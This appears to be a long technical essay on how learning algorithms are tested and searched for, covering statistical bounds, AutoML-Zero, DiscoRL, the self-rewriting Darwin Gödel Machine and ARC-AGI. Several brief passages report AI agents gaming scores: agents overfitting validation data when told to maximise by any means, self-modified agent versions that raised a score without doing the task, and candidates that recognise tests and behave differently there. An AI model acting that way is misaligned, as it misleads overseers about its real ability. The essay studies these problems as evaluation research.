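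A simpler remedy is to give the winner new tests. Its score on these is unbiased, and 300 passes in a row are good evidence of an error rate under 1 per cent. But this doesn't remove the need for 55 billion tests. If the first round was too short, an enormous number of bad programs survived it, and the winner is probably one of them. The new tests will probably reject it, but then the tester has to try the next survivor, and so on. A borderline bad program has nearly a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests, so if the tester tries twenty of them, at least one will probably pass.

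### Using the same tests twice

Good tests are hard to make, so people reuse them. The calculation for a single candidate assumes that the candidate doesn't depend on the tests. This stops being true when an experimenter uses the scores to decide what to try next, which statisticians call working *adaptively*.

An attack by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt shows how much a single adaptive step can inflate a test score. In the attack, 1,000 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no tests by tossing coins. The attacker keeps the programs that get more than half right, reverses the answers of those that get fewer, and combines them all by majority vote. Each program is now right slightly more than half the time on these particular tests, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined program gets about 79 per cent right, compared with about 55 per cent for the best single program, but it is right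 only half the time on new questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) began the general study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. If the experimenter fixes a list of $k$ questions about the data in advance, the amount of data needed grows only with $\log k$. If each question may depend on earlier answers and the experimenter sees exact averages, the amount needed can grow in proportion to $k$.

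The remedy is to add carefully chosen noise to the answers, so that no single test item has much influence on what the experimenter sees. The number of adaptive questions a fast version can answer grows roughly as the square of the number of test items. A slow version can answer almost exponentially many, but its running time is exponential in the number of attributes each item has. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can do much better than the square, so unlimited compute lets the experimenter get more answers from the same test data.

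In *The Everlasting Database*, Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018) propose buying new data instead. Users pay for each question, and the proceeds pay for fresh samples. The total price of $M$ questions grows with $\log M$ if no question depends on earlier answers, and with $\sqrt{M}$ for a user whose questions may depend on the answers to their own earlier questions but not on anyone else's.

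A tester with enough data to cover every program in the search doesn't need any of this. Dwork and colleagues point out that adaptivity does no harm if the guarantee already covers every function the experimenter could choose. Someone with 55 billion random tests can reuse them while breeding and modifying programs as much as they like, as long as every candidate stays under 100 megabytes. A vote among 1,000 programs counts as one long program, which must itself stay under that limit.

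Reusing held-out data has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of serious harm. Bertran and colleagues suggest this is because successful methods have short descriptions, so the effective number of candidates is small. They had AI agents develop models for eight datasets, checking each attempt against the same validation data. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the results from the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5 per cent of the original agent's performance or beat it.

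The same agents overfitted badly when the experimenters gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was over 10 per cent better than the held-out result.

A test of general ability would probably report a separate score for each kind of task, which makes reusing the test riskier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) ran an attack like Blum and Hardt's on four collections of language-model tests. When the attacker saw only an overall score, and only when it set a new record, the attack produced a submission that ranked first on the reused tests but not on held-out ones in 49 per cent of trials on average. When the attacker saw task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, this happened in 95 per cent of trials.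 Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem.

Kaggle's good record probably doesn't carry over to an exhaustive search. People and AI agents mostly try sensible ideas, but an exhaustive search also tries every program that fits the test items by accident, so the worst-case bound is the right one to use.

### Judging the learner or the trained model

So far, a test has been something a candidate passes or fails, but one fair trial of a learning algorithm can use up a whole training set. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows this and separates two questions that people often treat as one.

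Let $P$ be the source of the data and $\hat f_n$ the model that an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces from $n$ examples. The error rate of this particular model on new examples is $R_P(\hat f_n)$. The error rate of the algorithm is the average

$$R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_P(\hat f_n)\big]$$

over all the training sets of $n$ examples that $P$ might supply. To judge the model, one can simply try it on held-out examples. But another training set might have led the same algorithm to a much worse model, so this doesn't settle how good the algorithm is.

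Luo and Barber define a black-box test generously. The tester has $N$ real examples and works in rounds:

1. Put together a training set from real examples, repeated ones or invented ones, using everything learned in earlier rounds.
2. Run the algorithm on it and examine the resulting model as closely as desired.
3. Stop after any finite number of rounds, and either certify the algorithm or decline to.

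The tester isn't allowed to read the algorithm's code but can use unlimited compute. For every algorithm and every source of data, if the algorithm's error rate is $\tau$ or more, the test must have at most an $\alpha$ chance of certifying it. The test's *power* is its chance of certifying an algorithm whose error rate is below $\tau$.

Luo and Barber assume that an example can take infinitely many values. Their Theorem 1 covers errors of unlimited size, such as squared errors, and says that the power is never above $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, the tester could do as well by rolling a twenty-sided die. Theorem 2 covers errors with a maximum size. The power is then at most

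$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\tilde\tau - R}{R^{\max}-\tilde\tau}\right)^{N/n},$$

where $R$ is the algorithm's error rate, $R^{\max}$ is the worst that any model could do, and $\tilde\tau = \tau\left(1+\frac{1/\alpha-1}{N}\right)$ is barely above $\tau$ when $N$ is large.

Theorem 3 shows that a very simple test nearly reaches this limit when every prediction is either right or wrong. The tester splits the data into $K$ batches of $n+1$ examples, trains the algorithm on $n$ examples from each batch, and asks about the one left over. Each batch gives one independent result. As long as $\alpha$ is below $(1-\tau)^K$, the power is

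$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\tau - R}{1-\tau}\right)^{K},$$

or 1 if that is smaller. When $R^{\max}$ is close to 1, the two formulas almost agree, so resampling, cross-validation and invented data gain practically nothing.

Suppose the tester wants to certify an error rate under 10 per cent with $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, and the algorithm never makes a mistake. The expression in brackets is then 1/0.9.

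| Separate full training sets | Chance of certifying a perfect learner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 29 | 100% |

A learner with a true error rate of 5 per cent should also be certified, but a test with 29 training sets would certify it only 23 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take close to 200 training sets.

Selection raises these numbers further. If the search covers $2^{1000}$ candidates, which is every program of 125 bytes, the union bound requires dividing $\alpha$ by $2^{1000}$. The batch test then needs

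$$\frac{1000 \ln 2 + \ln 20}{\ln(1/0.9)} \approx 6{,}600$$

full training sets. Theorem 2 says nothing about such a tiny $\alpha$, so a cleverer test might manage with fewer. For programs up to 100 megabytes, the batch test needs 5.3 billion. If one training set is the 200 million tokens of web text that Kim, Kotha and colleagues allowed themselves, then 6,600 sets come to 1.3 trillion tokens and 5.3 billion sets to about $10^{18}$.

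The batches can come from different tasks. A tester could pick tasks at random from a pool, perhaps a language one time and a card game the next, and take one training set from each. For a perfect learner chosen in advance, 29 tasks would be enough, and the certificate would cover the average error over the pool. This is closer to a test of general learning, but an algorithm could be perfect on 91 per cent of tasks, always wrong on the rest, and still have an average error under 10 per cent.

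### Why extra runs add so little

Surprisingly, unlimited runs on invented data don't help. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) shows why by comparing a perfect learner $\mathcal{A}$ with a copy $\mathcal{A}'$ that behaves identically, except that it returns a model that is always wrong if its training set contains one particular number. The tester makes a finite number of runs and there are infinitely many numbers, so there is a number that the test will almost certainly never try.

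Suppose the real source produces that number about once in 95,000 examples, and a training set has 10,000. About one training set in ten contains the number, so $\mathcal{A}'$ has an error rate of 10 per cent, and the test is allowed to certify it at most 5 per cent of the time. But a tester with only 10,000 real examples has a 90 per cent chance of not seeing the number, in which case $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{A}'$ look identical. The test therefore can't certify $\mathcal{A}$ more than about 5/0.9 = 5.6 per cent of the time, which is the first figure in the table.

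Kim and Barber found a limit of the same form for tests of *stability*, meaning that removing one training example rarely changes a prediction by much. Suppose a tester has one training set's worth of labelled data, wants to show that large changes happen at most 10 per cent of the time, and accepts a 10 per cent chance of wrongly certifying the algorithm. The test's power is then at most 11 per cent, and two runs of the algorithm are enough to reach that limit. Knowing that the algorithm only produces straight lines, or even constants, hardly helps.

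Luo and Barber proved that the limit in Theorem 2 still applies when the tester knows the algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one training example changes its error little on average, unless the algorithm is extremely stable. With 10,000 training examples and errors between 0 and 1, the limit applies if removing one example may change the error by as much as 0.0002 on average. The altered learner $\mathcal{A}'$ easily meets that standard, because the removed example is hardly ever the one that makes it fail.

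If an algorithm is much more stable than this, every training set leads to nearly the same error rate, so testing one trained model is enough. But the tester would have to know that the algorithm is that stable, and black-box testing can't establish even ordinary stability without many training sets' worth of data.

Other assumptions can reduce the data needed. *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (2026) gives a data-efficient way to evaluate black-box predictors, but its guarantee assumes that the functions involved are fairly smooth in a technical sense. That may be reasonable for methods that people designed, but nobody could be sure it holds for a program found by enumeration.

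### Where unlimited compute helps

The trick with the fatal number needs infinitely many possible numbers, but a computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits. In *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, Luo and Barber (2024) therefore also consider data that can take only finitely many values. They find that when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only method of certifying stability that works for every algorithm. Such a search is hopeless on real computers. If each example is a 20-bit input with a yes-or-no answer, there are $2^{2100}$ possible training sets of 100 examples.

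Yitz's imaginary laptop could run a candidate on every possible training set, so the tester would find the fatal number wherever it was. The tester would still need real data to estimate how often that number comes up.

Sifakis (2023) writes in *Testing System Intelligence* that exhaustive testing is possible only for systems without memory whose inputs come from a finite set. A learner has to remember what it has seen, so the tester must try sequences of inputs, which can be of any length. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025), one can never be sure that a black box is correct without a strong assumption, such as a limit on its number of internal states.

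A tester who runs candidates in an emulator can limit their memory. A program with $b$ bits of memory has at most $2^b$ states, and it can get to any reachable state in fewer than $2^b$ steps. With unlimited compute, the tester could try every input sequence up to that length and see everything the program might do, including in Dobrev's 1,001st game. For a megabyte of memory, the sequences would have up to $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ steps. The tester would still need to know the right response in each case.

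Testing in simulated worlds is much easier. If someone can specify a pool of worlds exactly, the laptop can use truly random numbers to generate 55 billion or even 2.8 trillion of them. That solves the statistical problem for that pool, even when the candidate algorithms are 100 megabytes long and nobody can understand them.

Unlimited compute doesn't produce more real data. Suppose a candidate is meant to learn to forecast an economy from fifty years of records. The simple test requires 29 separate economies with fifty years of records each, even if the candidate is perfect and is the only one the tester is considering. Real economies also influence one another, so they wouldn't count as independent.

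### Inputs the tests leave out

Every bound here assumes that the candidate's later work comes from the same source as the tests. An error rate below 1 per cent means that the candidate fails less than 1 per cent of the pool the tester picked from. It doesn't limit failures on anything else, as a very simple program shows:

1. Read the input.
2. If it has at most a million characters, do what a good learner would do.
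3. Otherwise, print zero.

If no test is longer than a million characters, this program passes whenever the good learner does. The tester could add a longer test, but a program with a higher limit in step 2 would pass that too. For any finite set of tests, some program of this type passes them all and fails on every longer input, and it needs only a little more code than the good learner. This is consistent with the union bound, because the source of the tests never produces the longer inputs, so failing on them doesn't add to the error rate.

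A candidate that can recognise tests by any feature that distinguishes them from real use can exploit the same gap. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that even exhaustive testing in one setting may fail to distinguish two systems that behave the same way there but differently elsewhere.

The source can also change without anyone intending it. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, and tried to match the original collection methods. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, largely because the new images differed from the old ones, not because the original test sets had been reused. An unintended difference in the images therefore lowered accuracy by several times the 1 per cent that 55 billion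 tests can guarantee.

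## AutoML-Zero, DiscoRL and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have also searched for learning algorithms on real computers. The results depended on how people designed each search and on the test they used to pick the winner.

### Programs built from school mathematics

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to find complete learning algorithms with as little human guidance as they could manage. Each candidate is a short program in three parts:

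- Setup prepares the memory before training starts.
- Predict sees an example, such as an image, and makes a prediction.
- Learn then sees the right answer and may change the memory.

The programs can use 65 operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine, multiplying a vector by a matrix or drawing a random number. The team chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and everything specific to machine learning.

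To score a candidate, the computer runs Setup once and then alternates Predict and Learn over a set of training examples. It then runs Predict alone on new examples and measures the accuracy. It repeats this for up to ten tasks and uses the median accuracy as the score. Any test of a learning algorithm has to provide something to learn from before measuring performance, and the training examples do this in each task.

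The search starts with a population of empty programs. At each step it deletes the oldest one, picks ten at random, copies the best of the ten, and usually changes the copy. A change can add or remove a line, rewrite one of the three parts at random, or alter a single detail of a line.

The main experiments ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. Each core could process 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, partly because the system recognised programs that behaved the same way as earlier ones and reused their scores. At that rate, one experiment covers 9 to 43 trillion programs. Predict and Learn could together have up to 66 lines, each using one of 58 operations. The choice of operations alone gives more than $10^{116}$ combinations, so even this small language has far too many programs for any physical computer to list.

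Good programs are very rare. Real and colleagues tested random programs on linear regression, one of the easiest tasks in statistics, and restricted the search to the necessary operations and the length of known solutions. Even then, only about one program in 10 million did better than a hand-written method. Evolution found good programs five times as efficiently as random search. On data with a more complicated pattern, evolution still succeeded, while random search found nothing.

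### One teacher or a hundred

In one experiment, candidate programs had to predict the outputs of "teachers", small neural networks with random weights. The experiment produced both a program that had already learned to do this and a program that could learn to do it.

When the search used a single teacher, the best program copied the teacher's structure and had the teacher's weights written into its code. With 100 teachers, each with different weights, the best program found each teacher's weights by backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, which traces errors back through the network to correct its weights. No operation in the language calculates a derivative, so the search had to build that calculation from simpler steps. The researchers made this easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs and fixing the length of each part of the program.

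The main experiments removed those restrictions and used CIFAR-10. Each task was to distinguish two of its ten image classes. Of the 45 possible pairs, 36 were used for the search and nine for choosing among the winners of different runs. Half the cores worked on handwritten digits instead, for variety. The researchers also shrank the images by mixing their pixels at random, in a different way for each task, so a program with stored weights would have failed on the next task.

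In 13 of 20 runs, the winning program did better on the nine unused pairs than a hand-designed two-layer neural network. The team then ran a final test of the best winner on full-size images that had not been used in the search. For this test, they retuned the program's constants and gave the hand-designed methods as much computing as the evolved program had received. They also tested the program on pairs from three other image collections.

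| Images | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.1% | 85.1% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet (reduced in size) | 80.8% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The margins over the two-layer network are small, and that network was a very simple baseline even in 2020. The language cannot practically express some techniques that the best image classifiers relied on.

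### Reading the winning code

The winning program's raw code was hard to read because evolution leaves in many lines that do nothing. Software first deleted the lines that could not affect a prediction. The researchers then looked for snippets that recurred across separate runs. To test a snippet, they removed it, retuned the program and measured how much accuracy it lost. If the snippet seemed to matter, they also inserted it into simpler programs to see whether it helped there.

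Four of the six interesting snippets in the best program contributed to its accuracy. Removing the one that adds up the weights from every stage of training and uses the total for prediction lowered accuracy the most, by 4.1 percentage points. This snippet resembles a technique people already knew, called weight averaging. Of the other three, one multiplies two versions of the input together, one keeps the size of each correction constant, and one adds noise to the input. All three also have human-made counterparts.

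The weight-averaging snippet depends on the scoring procedure, which runs Learn after every training example but never during the accuracy test. Predict ends by switching to the accumulated weights, and Learn begins by switching back, so the accumulated weights are used only once training has stopped. The program therefore behaves differently in training and in testing, which nobody asked for but which is harmless and useful here.

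Other experiments started from the two-layer network and changed the conditions. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs produced an algorithm that added noise inside the network, compared with none of 30 with 800 examples. With little training time, all 30 runs produced an algorithm that made the corrections smaller as training went on, compared with 3 of 30 with more time. With ten kinds of picture instead of two, 24 of 30 runs produced an algorithm that used the average of the weights to set the size of the corrections. The researchers don't know why that helps.

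Some evolved programs could not be transferred to new data until someone understood them. For example, a program might set its learning rate, the size of each correction, to the length of a vector because that value worked well on the small images used in the search. Larger images make the vector longer, and accuracy can collapse. Retuning the program's constants doesn't help, since the learning rate isn't one of them. A person had to find the line that set the learning rate and replace it with a constant. A black-box test on larger images would have revealed the failure, but not which line caused it.

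### A learning rule in a neural network

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues searched for a learning rule in the form of a neural network. The network, called LPG, determines how an agent changes after each stretch of play. They trained it only in toy worlds, such as small grids with objects to collect.

LPG takes as input the rewards, whether the game has ended, how probable the agent considered the action it took, and 30 other numbers that the agent produces. The researchers gave those numbers no meaning, so the rule determines what they should predict. In the grid worlds, they came to encode how much reward lay ahead, which is also the central quantity in most hand-designed methods. The rule then transferred to Atari, where agents trained with it beat human scores on 14 games but did worse overall than agents trained with A2C, a standard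 hand-designed algorithm.

LPG's inputs don't include the screen or the list of available buttons. This lets it work with any game and prevents most memorization, because a rule without information about the screen cannot store the right move for each position. In a search over all programs, the tests would have to prevent memorization.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025), a *Nature* paper from Google DeepMind, scaled the approach up. Its system, DiscoRL, also keeps its rule in a network, called the meta-network. The meta-network takes a stretch of an agent's play as input and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and for its predictions, some of which again have no preset meaning. The agent then adjusts its outputs towards these targets. At first the meta-network's weights are random, so the rule is too.

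To improve the rule, the system works out how a slightly different rule would have changed the agent, and how that would have changed the agent's reward. If $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters, $\eta$ for the rule's and $J$ for the expected reward, this is the *meta-gradient*:

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\,(\nabla_\eta \theta)\,(\nabla_\theta J(\theta))\,\big].$$

Suppose the agent has one parameter, $\theta$, and the rule changes it by adding $\eta$ times some signal from the last game. If the signal was 2, raising $\eta$ by 0.01 would have raised $\theta$ by 0.02. If each unit of $\theta$ adds 3 points of reward, the agent would have earned about 0.06 more, so the system raises $\eta$ a little. In DiscoRL, $\eta$ stands for all the weights of the meta-network, and the calculation goes back through a series of the agent's updates. Many agents share one rule while each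 plays in its own environment, and the system averages the changes to $\eta$ calculated from each agent.

This search uses much more information than AutoML-Zero's. Evolution tests whether a random change raises the score, while a meta-gradient gives a direction of improvement for every weight at once. But meta-gradients only work on rules that can change smoothly, which excludes most programs.

### Disco57 and Disco103

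The team produced two rules, each named after the number of environments in its search. The search for Disco57 used 57 Atari games. The search for Disco103 added 16 games from ProcGen, a collection that generates new levels automatically, and 30 three-dimensional tasks from DMLab-30.

A summary of the *Nature* paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, reports that Disco57 used 1,024 Google TPUv3 cores for 64 hours and Disco103 used 2,048 for 60 hours. The search found its best Atari rule after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in all. *GREMLIN* (2026) followed the same procedure on a budget about 150 times smaller, with agents that received short lists of numbers instead of images. The researchers expected such agents to need less experience, but did not establish that the shorter runs were long enough.

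On Atari, Disco57 scored 13.86, averaged over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. It beat every published hand-designed rule in the comparison, including that of MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of each game and plans with it. New agents learned the games from scratch, but the search had already shaped the rule on the same 57 games, so the score is not a held-out test of the rule.

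The results on other games are better evidence of generality. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. It also came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, without using the hand-made subtasks that people often add for NetHack.

Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark. Its gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are unsurprising, since its search included them. But it also did better on games that neither search had used, reaching human level on Crafter and coming close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. More varied environments apparently produced a more general rule, although Disco103's search also used nearly twice as much compute.

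Oh and colleagues could explain a little of how the rule works. The predictions without preset meaning often rise just before something important happens, such as a large reward. They also carry information about how undecided the agent will soon be, and draw on different parts of the screen from those that matter for choosing actions. Disturbing the later predictions changes the targets for the present ones, so the rule evidently uses its own predictions to teach the agent, as many hand-designed methods do. This explanation falls well short of the line-by-line account that Real and colleagues could give of their best program, and nobody can yet state DiscoRL's rule in a form that a person could check.

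### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The Gödel machine would change its own code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test score. They argue that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system is worthwhile. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

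Their system starts from one simple coding agent, a Python program built around a language model. The agent can run commands and edit files. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some.
2. Let the parent read the logs of its own test run and propose an improvement to itself.
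3. Let the parent write the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The score affects how often an agent becomes a parent, but the archive also keeps weak agents. This mattered because the line that led to the best agent includes two versions that scored lower than their parents.

Each run made 80 new agents. A run on SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects, took about two weeks and raised the share of tasks solved from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were sensible, and a human engineer might have made them. The best agents could view and replace part of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a task, and use a language model to choose among those attempts.

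Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts switched off. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed, so having better agents write the next ones does seem to help. Without the archive, a single bad change made later progress harder.

The Polyglot figures are for the full benchmark. On the 50 tasks used in the search, the best agent scored 38.0 per cent, over seven points higher, while the original agent scored about 14 per cent on both sets of tasks. A score on 50 tasks has a standard error of roughly seven points, so picking the highest scorer could easily account for the difference. Some versions the system produced raised a score without doing the task.

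The improvements carried over to a different benchmark and a newer language model. The best agent from the search on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The best agent from the search on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent compared with the original agent's 20.0 per cent. When a newer language model replaced the one used in the search, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

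The language model never changed, so the system searched for better ways to use a trained model, not for a learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues say their framework could in principle let agents rewrite their own training code, but they leave that to future work because training language models is expensive.

The method of choosing parents is also fixed, but later systems have revised some of these fixed parts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. In Hyperagents, another successor, the procedure for making changes can itself change, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

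### Letting a language model propose the algorithm

A language model can also propose learning algorithms directly, as readable code. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this with training a neural network to serve as the learning rule. They searched for parts of reinforcement learning algorithms in one set of environments, then tested the best ones in those environments and in others.

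One of these parts limits how far an agent may change in a single update. For this part, the language model's proposals did significantly worse than the neural network in the environments used for the search, but did better than every other method in new ones. Goldie and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the proposals started from PPO, a widely used human-designed algorithm, and stayed close to it. A tester who selected by score on the search environments would have picked the rule that generalised less well.

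The language model also needed to try only tens of algorithms, whereas an earlier evolutionary search for a single readable formula had evaluated 30,000. But the language model needed a good algorithm to start from, so Goldie and colleagues couldn't use it at all for LPG. It also failed badly on a rule with many unusual inputs. They consider neural networks practically the only option for such rules, although people can hardly interpret the result. They ran each search only once, because of the cost.

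In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to steer a language model away from existing methods by telling it not to use several standard mechanisms, including learned estimates of future reward. The model rewrote and combined update rules over ten generations, and each candidate rule trained agents from scratch five times in each of five environments. A generation took about 30 hours on four A100 graphics processors.

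They then tested the two best rules in ten environments, five of them new. One rule, CG-FPD, clearly won on one new task, a simulated swimmer, with 248 points against 95 for the best standard algorithm. It tied on another new task and lost on the other three. On a walking task it scored 1,604 against 4,595. The team tuned each rule's settings separately for every environment, including the new ones, so even these results are not fully held out.

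The selection test credited each rule with the best performance its agents reached at any point in training, whether or not they kept it up, so agents trained with the winning rules often reached a high score and then lost it. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the rules recombine known mechanisms and are not fundamentally new, even though the search forbade the most common ones.

*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that Google DeepMind has used its coding agent AlphaEvolve in a similar way to find algorithms for games with hidden information. To test such search methods more broadly, *DiscoGen* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates algorithm-discovery tasks in fields that include language modelling, detecting speech from brain recordings and predicting greenhouse gases.

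### How much people built in

None of these searches was blind, but they left very different things for the computer to find.

| Search | People fixed | The search chose |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Three-part structure, types of memory, list of operations | Every line of the program |
| DiscoRL | Design of the agent, the rule's inputs and outputs, how agents follow the targets | The weights of the rule's network |
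| Darwin Gödel Machine | The language model, how to pick parents | The agent's tools, instructions and working methods |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | The agent's network, the training loop, a list of forbidden mechanisms | The code that turns experience into corrections |

AutoML-Zero comes closest to blind search, and it got only slightly past a two-layer network. The other searches achieved more impressive results by starting much nearer to the answer. Searches that use a language model contain the most human knowledge, because the models are trained on a great deal of text about machine learning, though this knowledge is less visible than a list of operations.

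With unlimited compute, one could test every AutoML-Zero program instead of a few trillion, but the tasks have too few test images to score that many programs reliably. By the bound for comparing scores, measuring $58^{66}$ programs on one task to within a percentage point takes about 1.4 million test images, and each task had 2,000. Evolution needs fewer partly because it never tests most of the programs that would pass by luck.

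### What success on new tasks shows

DiscoRL's third place in NetHack rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, because a rule that had only memorised Atari could not have done so well. DiscoRL has therefore found a rule that works across quite different games. This is the strongest evidence of generality from any of these searches.

The evidence still covers a limited range of tasks. DiscoRL was tested only on games and game-like tasks in which the agent picks from a list of actions, so the results don't show whether it works on robots, which need continuous movements. AutoML-Zero's winning algorithm only told two kinds of picture apart, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents only wrote code. The researchers also chose the new tasks themselves. The guarantee that 29 tasks can certify a perfect learner holds only if the tasks are drawn at random from a defined pool, and nobody has defined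 a pool of everything a general learner should be able to learn.

Later tests of DiscoRL show that the effect of removing a component can depend on the size of the task. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared the rule with a version without its auxiliary component on a simple game called Catch. On an 8 × 8 grid, the reduced version recovered faster when the reward moved partway through. On a 16 × 16 grid, it did far worse, even when nothing changed. Someone who tested only the small grid might have removed a component that the rule needs on the larger one.

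*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested Disco103 in teams, where an agent's partners may also be learning. Disco103 responded differently from MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams, and adjusting Disco103's learning rate and tendency to explore made almost no difference. The paper attributes the contrast to the discovered rule itself. If such a rule fails in a new setting, nobody can repair it by replacing one faulty line, as people did with the AutoML-Zero programs.

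## ARC-AGI as a test of how fast a system learns

DiscoRL's scores show how well its agents played, but not how much the rule's success depended on the games used to develop it. A test that ignores this can't distinguish a system that learns quickly from one that had extensive preparation. In 2019, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, raised this objection to most AI testing and designed a set of puzzles to address it.

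### Buying skill

Skill at chess is good evidence of general intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this inference fails for machines, because their makers can give them as much skill as they like by building in knowledge, as programmers did with Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

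Chollet's extreme case is a table that stores a good action for each of many situations and treats a new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough entries, it can master any video game, but it never gets better at handling situations unlike the stored ones. With unlimited compute, someone could fill in such a table for any world a computer can simulate, so high skill in those worlds would be very weak evidence of an ability to learn.

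Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they couldn't have known about in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. For a single task, the core of the formula is roughly

$$\frac{GD}{P + E},$$

where $P$ is the share of the solution that the system had built in, $E$ is the relevant information it got from practice, and $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the practice material doesn't reveal. The full measure averages over a range of tasks and gives more weight to the more valuable ones. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, adds up an agent's rewards without asking how it came by its skill.

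All three quantities depend on description lengths. Suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already has the candidate's code needs only 50 more bits to specify that solution. Then 95 per cent of the solution was built into the candidate. Defining this percentage doesn't require understanding how the candidate works. With unlimited compute, a tester could estimate it by trying every program up to some time limit, but would need to know a good solution first.

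Chollet tries to hold knowledge and practice roughly constant. The test uses tasks that are new to the system and its developers, gives only a few examples of each, and relies on knowledge that everyone has. Chollet takes this shared knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in psychology. It includes basic geometry and the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes, that some objects pursue goals, and that small collections can be counted.

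A program search takes the developer's place. Once the search has used a puzzle to choose among candidate programs, that puzzle is no longer new to the chosen program, even if no human has ever seen it.

### Grids with an unstated rule

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. Here is a small invented puzzle in the same format, with digits for colours and dots for empty cells:

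```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
3 . .     . . .      . . 4     . . .      . 6 .     ? ? ?
. . .  →  . . .      . . .  →  . . 4      . 7 .  →  ? ? ?
. 8 .     3 8 .      . . 8     . . 8      . . .     ? ? ?
```

In the first example, the 3 drops to the bottom row. In the second, the 4 drops until it lands on the 8. The natural rule is that everything falls until something stops it, so in the answer the 7 is at the bottom and the 6 is just above it. But "only cells in the top row fall" also fits both examples, and under that rule the test grid would not change. People choose the first rule because they know how objects behave. A table of earlier answers doesn't help, because each puzzle has its own rule.

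In Chollet's terms, the system under test must produce a small program, such as "let every cell fall", that handles new grids for this one puzzle. That program corresponds to a trained model, and the system that produced it corresponds to a learning algorithm.

The winning entry in the first competition, in 2020, used program search. It tried combinations of hand-written operations by brute force and solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. Most of the best entries worked this way for another three years.

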